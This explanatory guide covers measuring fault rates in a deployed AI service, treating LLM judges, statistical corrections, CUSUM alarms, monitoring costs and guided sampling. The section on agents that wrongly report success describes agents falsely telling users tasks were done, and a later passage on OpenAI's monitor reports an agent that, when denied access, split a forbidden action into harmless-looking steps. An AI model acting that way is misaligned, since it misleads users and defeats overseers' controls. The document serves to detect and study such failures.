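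Accuracy also depended on the source of the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers to 200 of the questions, every judge did worse on every kind of error, by as much as 40 percentage points on invented facts, even though GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. A judge's 97% accuracy on one set is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on live traffic.

Some judges were easily misled. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly both before and after the flawed answer was padded in only 51% of pairs, compared with 93% for Sonnet. Li and colleagues also compared judges' results on an existing benchmark with their results on a version designed to exploit their biases. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 47 points on the second version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.

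The seven judges ranked similarly on all six benchmarks when measured by how often they chose the correct answer in both orders. That measure is of little use to an operator who scores conversations one at a time, because there is no second answer to swap. Scoring a single answer is probably also harder than comparing two, since the judge has no correct answer beside it that would reveal the missing condition. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. The operator can test a judge by planting known errors of each kind in copies of the service's own conversations and checking which ones it catches.

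### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the operator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true fault rate from the flag rate. The equation for a classifier's flag rate applies to a judge too:

Observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

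True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same formula for language models. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, because the denominator is zero if the judge only guesses.

As before, suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.09% of the example service's conversations, and about 92% of those flags are wrong. The formula gives the correct fault rate of 0.1% only if the operator knows the specificity almost exactly.

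| Specificity the operator assumes | Corrected rate of serious faults |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Sensitivity matters much less, because assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 0.11%.

To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a point, people would have to label about 38,000 sound conversations. To estimate the fault rate to within a fifth of its value, they would have to label about 1.2 million. If people judged a random sample themselves, they would need only 96,000 conversations for the same precision. For faults this rare, the correction therefore needs more human work than it saves.

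The formula is much more useful for common problems. If 10% of conversations contained an unhelpful answer, the same three specificities would give corrected rates between 9.9% and 10.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a real use, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the specificity could be between about 91% and 99%, a range so wide that the formula would be useless for faults that occur in 0.1% of cases.

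The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new material as on the material used to measure them. Li and colleagues tried the correction on their own results, applying error rates from the full set of questions to the easier groups within it. The corrected accuracy was above 100% in 30 of 35 cases, including 174% for GPT-4o-mini on missing conditions.

A judge can also be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can even reverse a comparison, so that the worse model appears better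 with high apparent confidence. An operator who releases a new model therefore has to measure the judge's errors again on that model's answers.

### Combining model and human judgements

The operator can avoid carrying over error rates by measuring the judge's net error on current traffic. A model judges a large random sample, and both the model and people judge a smaller one drawn at random from the same traffic. The smaller sample must include conversations that the model passes, or people would never see the faults it misses. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives its name to this method:

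Estimated rate = model's rate in the large sample − (model's rate in the small sample − people's rate in the small sample)

Suppose the model marks 9.9% of 10,000 conversations as unhelpful. In a separate random sample of 200, it marks 20 and people mark 22. The model's rate in that sample is one percentage point below the human rate, so adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 10.9%.

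With large enough samples, the method gives valid intervals even if the model is a bad judge. The operator must draw the small human-labeled sample at random and must not use those conversations to improve the judge. Arawjo compares doing so to cheating, even if the operator only makes informal changes to the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes, because the judge would then seem more accurate on those conversations than on others. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the usual intervals become unreliable with few human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, and rare faults need far more.

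For serious faults at the example service, the basic formula makes the estimate worse. If people judged 10,000 conversations without a model, they would find about ten serious faults, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. Adding a model's verdicts on another 100,000 conversations would increase the margin to about 0.2 points, twice the fault rate. The model raises about 100 false alarms in the small sample, and chance variation in that number can exceed the ten real faults. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is still more precise in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

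A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's verdicts a weight, λ:

Estimated rate = people's rate in the small sample + λ × (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. With the best λ, the interval is in theory never wider than the one from human labels alone, according to *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). For serious faults at the example service, the best λ is only about 0.08.

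The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and people's. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

Effective labels = human labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all conversations judged))

The last column of the table below shows how much a model with 90% sensitivity could multiply the value of each human label if it judged an unlimited number of conversations.

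| Fault | Base rate | Specificity | ρ² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful answer | 10% | 99% | 0.80 | 5.0 times |
| Serious fault | 0.1% | 99% | 0.07 | 1.08 times |
| Serious fault | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.43 | 1.7 times |
| Serious fault | 0.1% | 99.99% | 0.81 | 5.3 times |

In Arawjo's simulations, the gains became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4 and were negligible below 0.2. A judge with 99% specificity is therefore very useful for estimating how often answers are unhelpful, but for serious faults it would only reduce the number of conversations people must review from about 96,000 to 89,000.

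The operator can further reduce the number of human readings by having people read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones, then correcting for the unequal chances of selection. If the model judged all million conversations in a day, the best split between the two groups would in theory need only about 16,000 human readings, nearly a quarter of them from the flagged conversations. But people would then find, on average, only about one missed fault among the roughly 12,000 unflagged conversations they read, so chance would strongly affect the estimate of how many faults the model misses.

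Even when a judge agrees closely with people, the operator still needs to correct its verdicts for bias. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not really differ, using a threshold that should produce a false difference 5% of the time. With a strongly biased judge, uncorrected verdicts produced a false difference about 37% of the time, even at a κ of 0.81. A judge with a slight preference for long replies could agree with people on almost every conversation and still consistently favour whichever version of a model writes more.

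### Agents that wrongly report success

All these methods save human work only if the model's verdicts are related to the fault. Advani found that model judges were little better than guessing at detecting one common fault of AI agents, the *false success*, in which an agent tells the user that it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might say it has paid a refund that does not appear in the database.

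Advani studied 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of each simulated system with the correct one, so it identifies failures without relying on what the agent said. The agents, which used models from eight families, failed in 1,730 runs. Advani classified these by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I am unable", and found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 were ambiguous. In a check of 200 cases, a person agreed with the program's labels 91.5% of the time (κ = 0.86). GPT-5 agreed with the person less often, in 83.5% of cases (κ = 0.71).

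False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani then asked five models, using five versions of the instructions, to judge whether the agent had completed the task in a sample of about 300 runs. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's last message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen.

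A simple detector did much better. Advani trained it on labelled runs to recognise false successes from the words and word pairs in the agent's last message. On tasks not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The next table shows how many false successes reviewers would find if they read only the most suspicious runs.

| Runs flagged | Found by the detector | Found by the best model judge | Most that judge could have found |
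|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 45% |

The 72% and 13% are not directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the detector's runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore find at most 22% of the false successes. The detector's 72% may also be too high. An AUROC of 0.83 would normally mean finding about half of the false successes, while 72% fits the AUROC of 0.94 that the detector reached when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.

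Even so, the detector's advantage is large. Adjusting to match the detector's mix of runs raises the judge's share to only about 16%, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the mix. But half of the runs the detector flagged at the 10% level were false alarms, so it is still far too unreliable to act alone.

The judges seem to have relied partly on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed, on average, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of honest failures so that the agent confidently claimed success, but left the agent's actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. This is good evidence that wording alone can mislead a judge, although most verdicts stayed the same.

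Wording can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the last message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Judges also did badly on a second benchmark, AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. There they saw only a list of the agent's actions, and Advani suggests that the judges took a long list as a sign of success.

The detector reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but there it only had to separate false successes from honest failures. That test avoids one weakness of the main study, where the same kinds of phrases helped both define and detect false successes. However, it doesn't show that the detector can tell false successes from real ones, which an operator would need it to do.

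The detector also transferred poorly between businesses. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70, depending on the type of detector. For the simplest type, adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised it to 0.79–0.83. The study used simulated customers, and several of the judges, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are no longer among the strongest models.

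When an agent's task leaves a record, the operator may not need a judge to detect a false success. For example, a program can check the database for the refund the agent claims to have paid. Advani recommends this kind of direct check when mistakes have serious consequences. In tau2-bench's telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, although those tasks may differ from the others in other ways. Advice such as the paracetamol reply leaves no such record, so a judge still has to read the conversation.

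## Speed and cost of each layer

The time between a fault and the response to it has four parts: recording the evidence, checking it, collecting enough of it to raise an alarm, and human action. The table gives these times for two faults at the example service. In the first, the classifier stops running. In the second, a new model version raises the rate of serious faults from 0.1% to 0.2% while a judge scores 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. The times for human action are assumptions.

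| Stage | Classifier stops: status telemetry | Fault rate doubles: sampled assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Under a second | Until the conversation ends |
| Checking | Up to 30 seconds, until the next reading | Seconds for a model, days or weeks for a team of people |
| Alarm | About another minute | About eight days |
| Human action | Half an hour to restart the classifier | Hours or days to find the cause |

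For status telemetry, a simple product gives the approximate delay before an alarm:

Delay ≈ polling interval × number of bad readings required

If a monitor takes a reading every 30 seconds and needs three bad ones in a row, the alarm comes within 90 seconds. About 1,000 conversations go unchecked in that time, and on average one of them contains a serious fault. Another 21,000 go unchecked during the half-hour repair. Polling every ten seconds would therefore help much less than having an engineer who can respond at night, or a simpler filter that takes over automatically.

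An alarm on the first bad reading, rather than the third in a row, would come a minute sooner, but if 1% of readings were bad by chance, it would produce about 29 false alarms a day. Three bad readings in a row would occur by chance only about once a year if readings were independent, but real glitches often last longer than one reading.

Checking the samples used to take up much of the time in sampled assessment. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. Human reviewers took days to weeks to label a sample. A language model takes less than 24 hours and costs about 95% less per thousand labels, so Pinterest now measures daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

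Even with faster checking, it takes time to collect enough evidence. Pinterest typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, but it averages the results over seven days before deciding whether to raise an alarm. It can then reliably detect relative changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

### Detecting a rise in the fault rate

If the judge assesses 1,000 conversations a day, it should find about one serious fault a day with the old model version and two a day with the new one. A single day with two faults is weak evidence that the new version is worse, because about a quarter of days with the old version would have two or more by chance.

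The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over many days. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) traces this kind of monitoring to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Xie argues, without running experiments, that operators should use it to watch language models for changes in hallucinations, refusals and other behaviour.

The test keeps a running sum that starts at zero. After each judged conversation, the operator adds a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is at a fault rate of 0.2% than at 0.1%:

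Fault: ln(0.002 ÷ 0.001) = +0.693

Sound conversation: ln(0.998 ÷ 0.999) = −0.001

New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

The sum never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later deterioration. It takes about 690 sound conversations to cancel one fault. Faults are normally about 1,000 conversations apart, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the fault rate doubles, they are about 500 apart and the sum climbs.

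The operator raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, *h*. With a threshold of 4, this takes at least six faults fairly close together. If conversations are independent and the judge is perfect, the standard approximations are:

Conversations until a true alarm ≈ (*h* + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.000387

Conversations between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.000307

The divisors are the sum's average rise per conversation when the fault rate is 0.2% and its average fall per conversation when the rate is 0.1%, ignoring the limit at zero.

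| Threshold | Conversations until a true alarm | Conversations between false alarms | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 14,000 | Alarm in 3 days, false alarm every 2 weeks |
| 4 | 7,800 | 160,000 | Alarm in 8 days, false alarm every 5 months |
| 6 | 12,900 | 1,290,000 | Alarm in 13 days, false alarm every 3½ years |

These figures are slightly low because the last fault usually carries the sum past the threshold. For a threshold of 4, a fuller calculation gives about 8,400 and 206,000.

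The new model version would cause about 8,000 extra serious faults across the service in the eight days before the alarm. Judging 10,000 conversations a day with a threshold of 6 would shorten that delay to about 31 hours and produce a false alarm roughly every four months.

The delay also depends on the size of the change. If the new version made one conversation in ten faulty, the same test would raise an alarm after about 60 conversations, or an hour and a half if the judge scored them as they arrived. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, even a test designed for that rise would need about 28,000 conversations, or four weeks. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to detect when model providers' answers get worse, gives the rule that delay grows with the inverse square of the change.

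Hospitals face the same trade-off. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) uses a CUSUM chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death within 30 days of surgery. In its example, a hospital with one operation a day sets the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is 5% over a year. The hospital must wait up to a month to learn the outcome of each operation, whereas a chatbot operator can judge a reply at once.

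The CUSUM in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) requires the operator to know the normal fault rate. If the example service's true normal rate were 0.15% instead of the assumed 0.1%, faults would be about 670 conversations apart. The sum would then fall between faults by only about as much as each fault adds. It would no longer tend to return to zero, and false alarms would occur about every three weeks. But estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value requires 96,000 judged conversations, which takes more than three months at 1,000 a day.

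Mistakes by the judge slow the test much more. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the judge's flag rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18% when the true fault rate doubled. A CUSUM designed for those two flag rates would need about 84,000 conversations, or nearly three months, to raise an alarm. If a person checked every flag, about 11 a day, the operator could run the test on confirmed faults and get an alarm after about 8,700 conversations. The checking would take less than an hour a day.

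### Repeated tests and changing judges

Operators often test recent scores against a baseline whenever a new score arrives. If nothing has changed, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, but hundreds of tests on the same stream are much more likely to give at least one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets. Repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from the other.

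Those tests were meant to detect changes in the judge. Li had the judge regularly rescore items from a fixed set of 200 human-labeled items. Because the items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge rather than the product. Li replaced the repeated tests with an *e-process*, a number that tends to grow as evidence accumulates that the judge has changed. An alarm is raised when the number crosses a threshold, which Li set so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the operator checks. In the experiments, about 3% of unchanged streams raised a false alarm.

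When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after 500 to 550 items. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, also kept false alarms below 10% when carefully calibrated. But it detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, so a low false-alarm rate is poor evidence that a test can detect small changes.

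Li also tested for a drop in product quality. A cheap judge scored every item and a stronger one scored a sample. Together they detected the drop in 41 of 60 runs on one dataset and 56 of 60 on the other, at about 64% of the cost of using the strong judge on everything. A setting that cost 21% as much as using the strong judge on everything missed most of the drops. When Li pooled the scores across topics, the monitor never detected a mild drop confined to one topic. Li created the drops by substituting poorly rated items, so these detection rates may not hold for real declines in quality.

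None of these tests helps if the score doesn't get worse when quality does. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined whether quality measures that take little compute could detect falling accuracy as a conversation grew longer. No test gave a reliable early warning. Accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, but measures of coherence and stability rose, so a more sensitive alarm on those measures would not have helped.

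### What judging costs

A model judge's price depends on how many tokens (pieces of words) it reads and writes. Suppose that judging one of the example service's conversations takes 4,000 input tokens, including the written criteria, and 300 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

4,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 + 300 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.008 + $0.003 = 1.1 cents

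The table compares this with a model that costs an eighth as much, which is the price ratio between Li's two judges, and with a person who takes five minutes at an assumed $40 an hour.

| Judge | One conversation | 1,000 a day | 1% of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | 0.14 cents | $1.40 | $14 | $1,400 |
| Model | 1.1 cents | $11 | $110 | $11,000 |
| Person | $3.33 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $3.3 million |

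A thousand human reviews take 83 hours, so reviewing all the traffic would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

The assumed model prices are realistic for 2026. Li paid $0.00156 for a strong judge to read about 600 tokens and write 30, which fits prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. But a judge that reasons at length before answering can cost several times more. Writing 3,000 output tokens instead of 300 would raise the cost to 3.8 cents a conversation, or $38,000 a day for all traffic. Long instructions also raise the cost, since the judge reads them with every item. Pinterest's policy prompt takes about 3,000 tokens, and Dobi and colleagues lower the cost by reusing the processed prompt and sending items in batches.

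Records of an AI agent's work can be much longer than a chat. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) shorten each record to a fixed size and send it to a model judge in a single call. On 73 failed runs, this cost an average of about 0.6 cents a run with GPT-5-mini. An existing method that calls the same model several times cost 3.4 cents a run and took more than eight times as long.

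The study also tested simple rules that mark each step's output as normal, a warning or an error. These rules need no model call once set up, but they flagged only 57% of failed runs in one set and 31% in the other, while model judges flagged between 72% and 100%. Many failures left no error message because the agent misunderstood a request and successfully carried out the wrong action. The comparison favors the judges, however, because every run was a failure, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

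An operator can make fewer model calls by using signals that take little compute to choose which runs to send to a model judge. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs a CUSUM on agents' behaviour and calls a model judge only when a case needs a closer look. For a narrow fault, a trained detector may be enough. Advani's detector for false claims of success takes about a millisecond per run, which is roughly 3,300 times faster than a model judge.

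Storage costs little by comparison. If each conversation takes up 15 kilobytes, the example service stores 15 gigabytes a day and about 5.5 terabytes a year. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of conversations would cost about $110 a month, though the main burden is protecting them. Status records are smaller, but a storage service that indexes them for fast searching will charge more.

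Checking false alarms can cost more than running the model that raises them. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity judged all the traffic, it would raise about 10,900 flags a day, most of them false. Checking each flag for five minutes would take about 900 hours and cost $36,000 a day, more than three times the cost of the model's judgements. At 99.9% specificity, the checks would take about 160 hours a day. A 1% sample would produce about 109 flags a day at 99% specificity, which would take about nine hours to check.

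After an alert at Pinterest, the team first reruns the model on the same items. Policy experts then review the flagged items that most affect the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real. These checks add to the delay, but Dobi and colleagues point out that when violations are rare, labelling errors usually push the estimate up, so a sudden rise is suspect.

A small amount of human review can still be worth the time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system whose team spent 30 minutes a week, or 26 hours a year, looking at what users received. These reviews kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. However, the paper covers only one team, and most of the failures it studied were ones that tests had missed.

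### Judging all the traffic

A large company could afford $11,000 a day to have a model judge every conversation. OpenAI does this for nearly all the work of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record of a run after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes of the run's end, the monitor assigns a category and severity and alerts staff to suspicious cases. The 30 minutes don't include the time staff take to investigate.

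By March 2026 the monitor had been operating for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real run triggered the highest severity level.

Full coverage is most valuable for rare and severe faults. At the example service, a catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would occur about every ten days. A judge that read every conversation would have a chance to catch each failure, while a 1% sample would include one about every 1,000 days. Full coverage also lets the operator act on each case instead of only estimating a rate.

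In one such case that OpenAI describes, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them. It has since built another system to follow agents through long tasks.

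Judging all the traffic removes sampling error but not the judge's own errors. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but those were cases people had been able to notice. It also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier in several respects than real use. Less than 0.1% of runs went unmonitored, but in 20 million runs that could still be up to 20,000. Most of the unmonitored runs came from unusual or local setups, so the monitored runs are a poor guide to them.

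If a judge read every conversation in the example service, a change in its flag rate would be detectable within hours. But the operator couldn't tell from the flags alone whether the service or the judge had changed. If the judge's specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, flags would rise by about 1,000 a day, slightly more than if the rate of serious faults had doubled. To tell which had changed, people would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations and some unflagged ones.

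Privacy is also a bigger obstacle for a public service than for an internal tool. OpenAI's monitor reads coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and people see only the suspicious ones. Customers with zero-retention agreements have not accepted even this limited review, and some users would object to a model reading every conversation they have about their health.

### Judging a run before it ends

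A monitor that reports half an hour after a run ends cannot prevent a deletion during that run. OpenAI hopes that faster monitoring will eventually allow checks before an agent acts. But a judge that works during a run has less information than one that works afterward.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured the difference on 237 solutions to physics problems. Eight models looked for errors in the reasoning without seeing the correct answer, judging either the finished solution or one step at a time with the later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

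| Measure | Finished solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

The drop in accuracy is small, and hiding the ending may not be the only cause. The step-by-step judges also made many more decisions, and a single flag at any step marked the whole solution as faulty. If each step had a 1% chance of a false flag, about 10% of sound ten-step solutions and 87% of sound 200-step agent runs would be marked faulty. The effect varied greatly between models, with DeepSeek-v4-flash wrongly flagging about 82% of the sound solutions and Fable 5 about 3%.

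Calibration can limit these false flags. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) chose an alarm threshold by counting how often it would interrupt a sound output at any point, so the limit on false alarms applied to the whole output instead of each step. When this simple monitor caught a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, it did so about halfway through. More elaborate sequential tests caught at least as many wrong solutions, but later. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures delay in tokens. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with learned scores caught the start of a hallucination within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler method, counting only detected hallucinations.

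Checking this quickly costs money. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a free signal, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. With false alarms limited to about 30%, this signal caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%. A language model that judges each step also has to reread the earlier steps. For a run of 20 steps with 500 tokens each, it would read 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000, which would cost about 21 cents instead of 2 at the prices above. An operator can reduce cost and false flags by running these checks only before actions that can't be undone.

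## Using the two layers together

Each morning, the operator of the example service can read the previous day's coverage alongside the judge's results for that day's sample. Together, they narrow down the possible explanations and suggest what to do next.

| Mechanism | Sampled quality | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Good | The service works, users made few demands on the classifier, or the judge missed the faults | Keep sampling, and send known-answer tests to check the classifier's verdicts |
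| Active | Bad | The classifier misjudges this content, or the faults lie outside its scope | Sort the faults into those it should have caught and those it could not have caught |
| Off | Good | Nobody in the sample needed the protection, or another safeguard, such as the model's own refusals, stood in for it | Restore the mechanism at once, then run the unchecked conversations through it |
| Off | Bad | The outage let harm through, or one bad release damaged both the classifier and the model | Fail closed or roll back the release, and find the affected users |

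The operator should fill in this table separately for each route into the service. Total coverage is 98%, so the classifier counts as active for the service as a whole, but it is off for the unconnected voice feature.

When the mechanism is off and quality is bad, the operator can look for the cause by comparing checked and unchecked conversations. An outage should raise the fault rate only among the unchecked ones, while a bad model release should raise it in both groups. The comparison needs large samples. If the outage doubled the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 conversations from each group would contain about 20 faults in the unchecked group and 10 in the checked group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The groups may also differ for other reasons. For example, long conversations may both time out and go wrong more often.

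### A missing mechanism that nobody has needed yet

An operator can easily overlook a mechanism that is off while quality looks good, because users have no reason to complain. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, one in 10,000 needs a crisis-referral notice, and a release stops the notice from appearing. A judge who reads 1,000 random conversations a day has about a 50% chance of seeing none of these cases in a week, during which 700 conversations go without the notice.

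For mechanisms that guard against rarer events, even judging all the traffic might show nothing wrong. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden deletion on average once every 100 days, at random times, and the permission check that should stop it has been off for *t* days. The chance that at least one attempt has got through is:

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − e^(−*t*/100)

The chance of at least one attempt is 1% after a day, 26% after a month and 97% after a year. Until the first attempt, every task could be faultless even though the customers' files are unprotected. The operator should therefore base the repair deadline on the harm one attempt could do, and good recent quality is not a reason to extend it.

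A good sample during an outage is also a poor reason to retire the check. Records from before the outage are better evidence, because they show what the check blocked and how often.

### Telemetry-guided sampling

The operator can also use status records to choose which conversations to judge. A risk score based on signals such as timeouts, error verdicts and classifier scores just below the threshold takes little compute. Suppose this score flags 2% of the example service's conversations, and these contain 80% of the serious faults.

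| Group | Conversations | Serious faults | Fault rate | Judged in a simple random sample | Judged with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 20,000 | 800 | 4% | 200 | 2,200 |
| Unmarked | 980,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 9,800 | 7,800 |

The operator can afford 10,000 judgements, and we assume a perfect judge again. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a simple random sample, it is:

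√(0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 10,000) = 0.032 percentage points

The best split, which statisticians call *Neyman allocation*, gives each group a share of the judgements in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results:

Marked: 20,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 3,900

Unmarked: 980,000 × √(0.000204 × 0.999796) ≈ 14,000

The marked group therefore gets about 22% of the judgements. Adding up the chance error from both groups, each weighted by its share of traffic, gives:

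√(0.02² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,200 + 0.98² × 0.000204 × 0.999796 ÷ 7,800) = 0.018 percentage points

A simple random sample would need about 31,000 judgements to match this. The calculation requires the fault rates in advance, but rough values from the previous month are enough. Even an equal split of 5,000 and 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.021 points.

The operator must then weight the results, as in the earlier example with Welsh conversations. Each marked conversation judged stands for 20,000 ÷ 2,200, or about 9.1, and each unmarked one for 980,000 ÷ 7,800, or about 126. If the judge finds 88 faults in the marked group and two in the other:

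Estimated faults = 88 × 9.1 + 2 × 126 ≈ 1,050, or 0.105% of traffic

The large weight on unmarked conversations makes the estimate fragile. About one time in five, the judge will find no faults among the 7,800. The estimate then falls to about 0.08%, and the usual interval (0.064% to 0.096%) excludes the true rate. The operator can avoid this false precision by using the rule of three for the unmarked group, which allows for up to 377 faults there. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in weighted estimates of rare model failures. When the guided sample covered few of the kinds of failure that occurred, the estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure appeared in the sample and determined the whole estimate. Direct sampling with the same number of labels was no better, because it usually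 found no failures.

A wrong flag in the unmarked group also counts 126 times. A judge with 99% specificity would raise about 78 false flags there, which would add nearly 10,000 nonexistent faults to the estimate. A person therefore needs to confirm the flags before anyone applies the weights.

#### Why the unmarked traffic needs reviewing

If the operator used all 10,000 judgements on marked conversations, the judge would find about 400 faults instead of 90. This is a sensible way to collect faults for engineers to fix. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) pursues a similar goal in testing by choosing which prompts to rerun to find failures that a first round missed.

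But reviewing only marked traffic cannot reveal faults that the score misses. Suppose users find a new way to get dangerous answers that the score doesn't detect, and faults in the unmarked group rise from 200 a day to 2,200. Total faults have tripled, but the fault rate in the marked group is still 4%. In a sample of 7,800 unmarked conversations, the judge would find about 18 faults instead of one or two.

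Dobi and colleagues describe a version of guided sampling that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. An item with no score gets the day's median. Pinterest uses the scores only to choose items, not to decide whether they break the rules. For a chatbot, where each conversation has one reader, the views would drop out of the formula.

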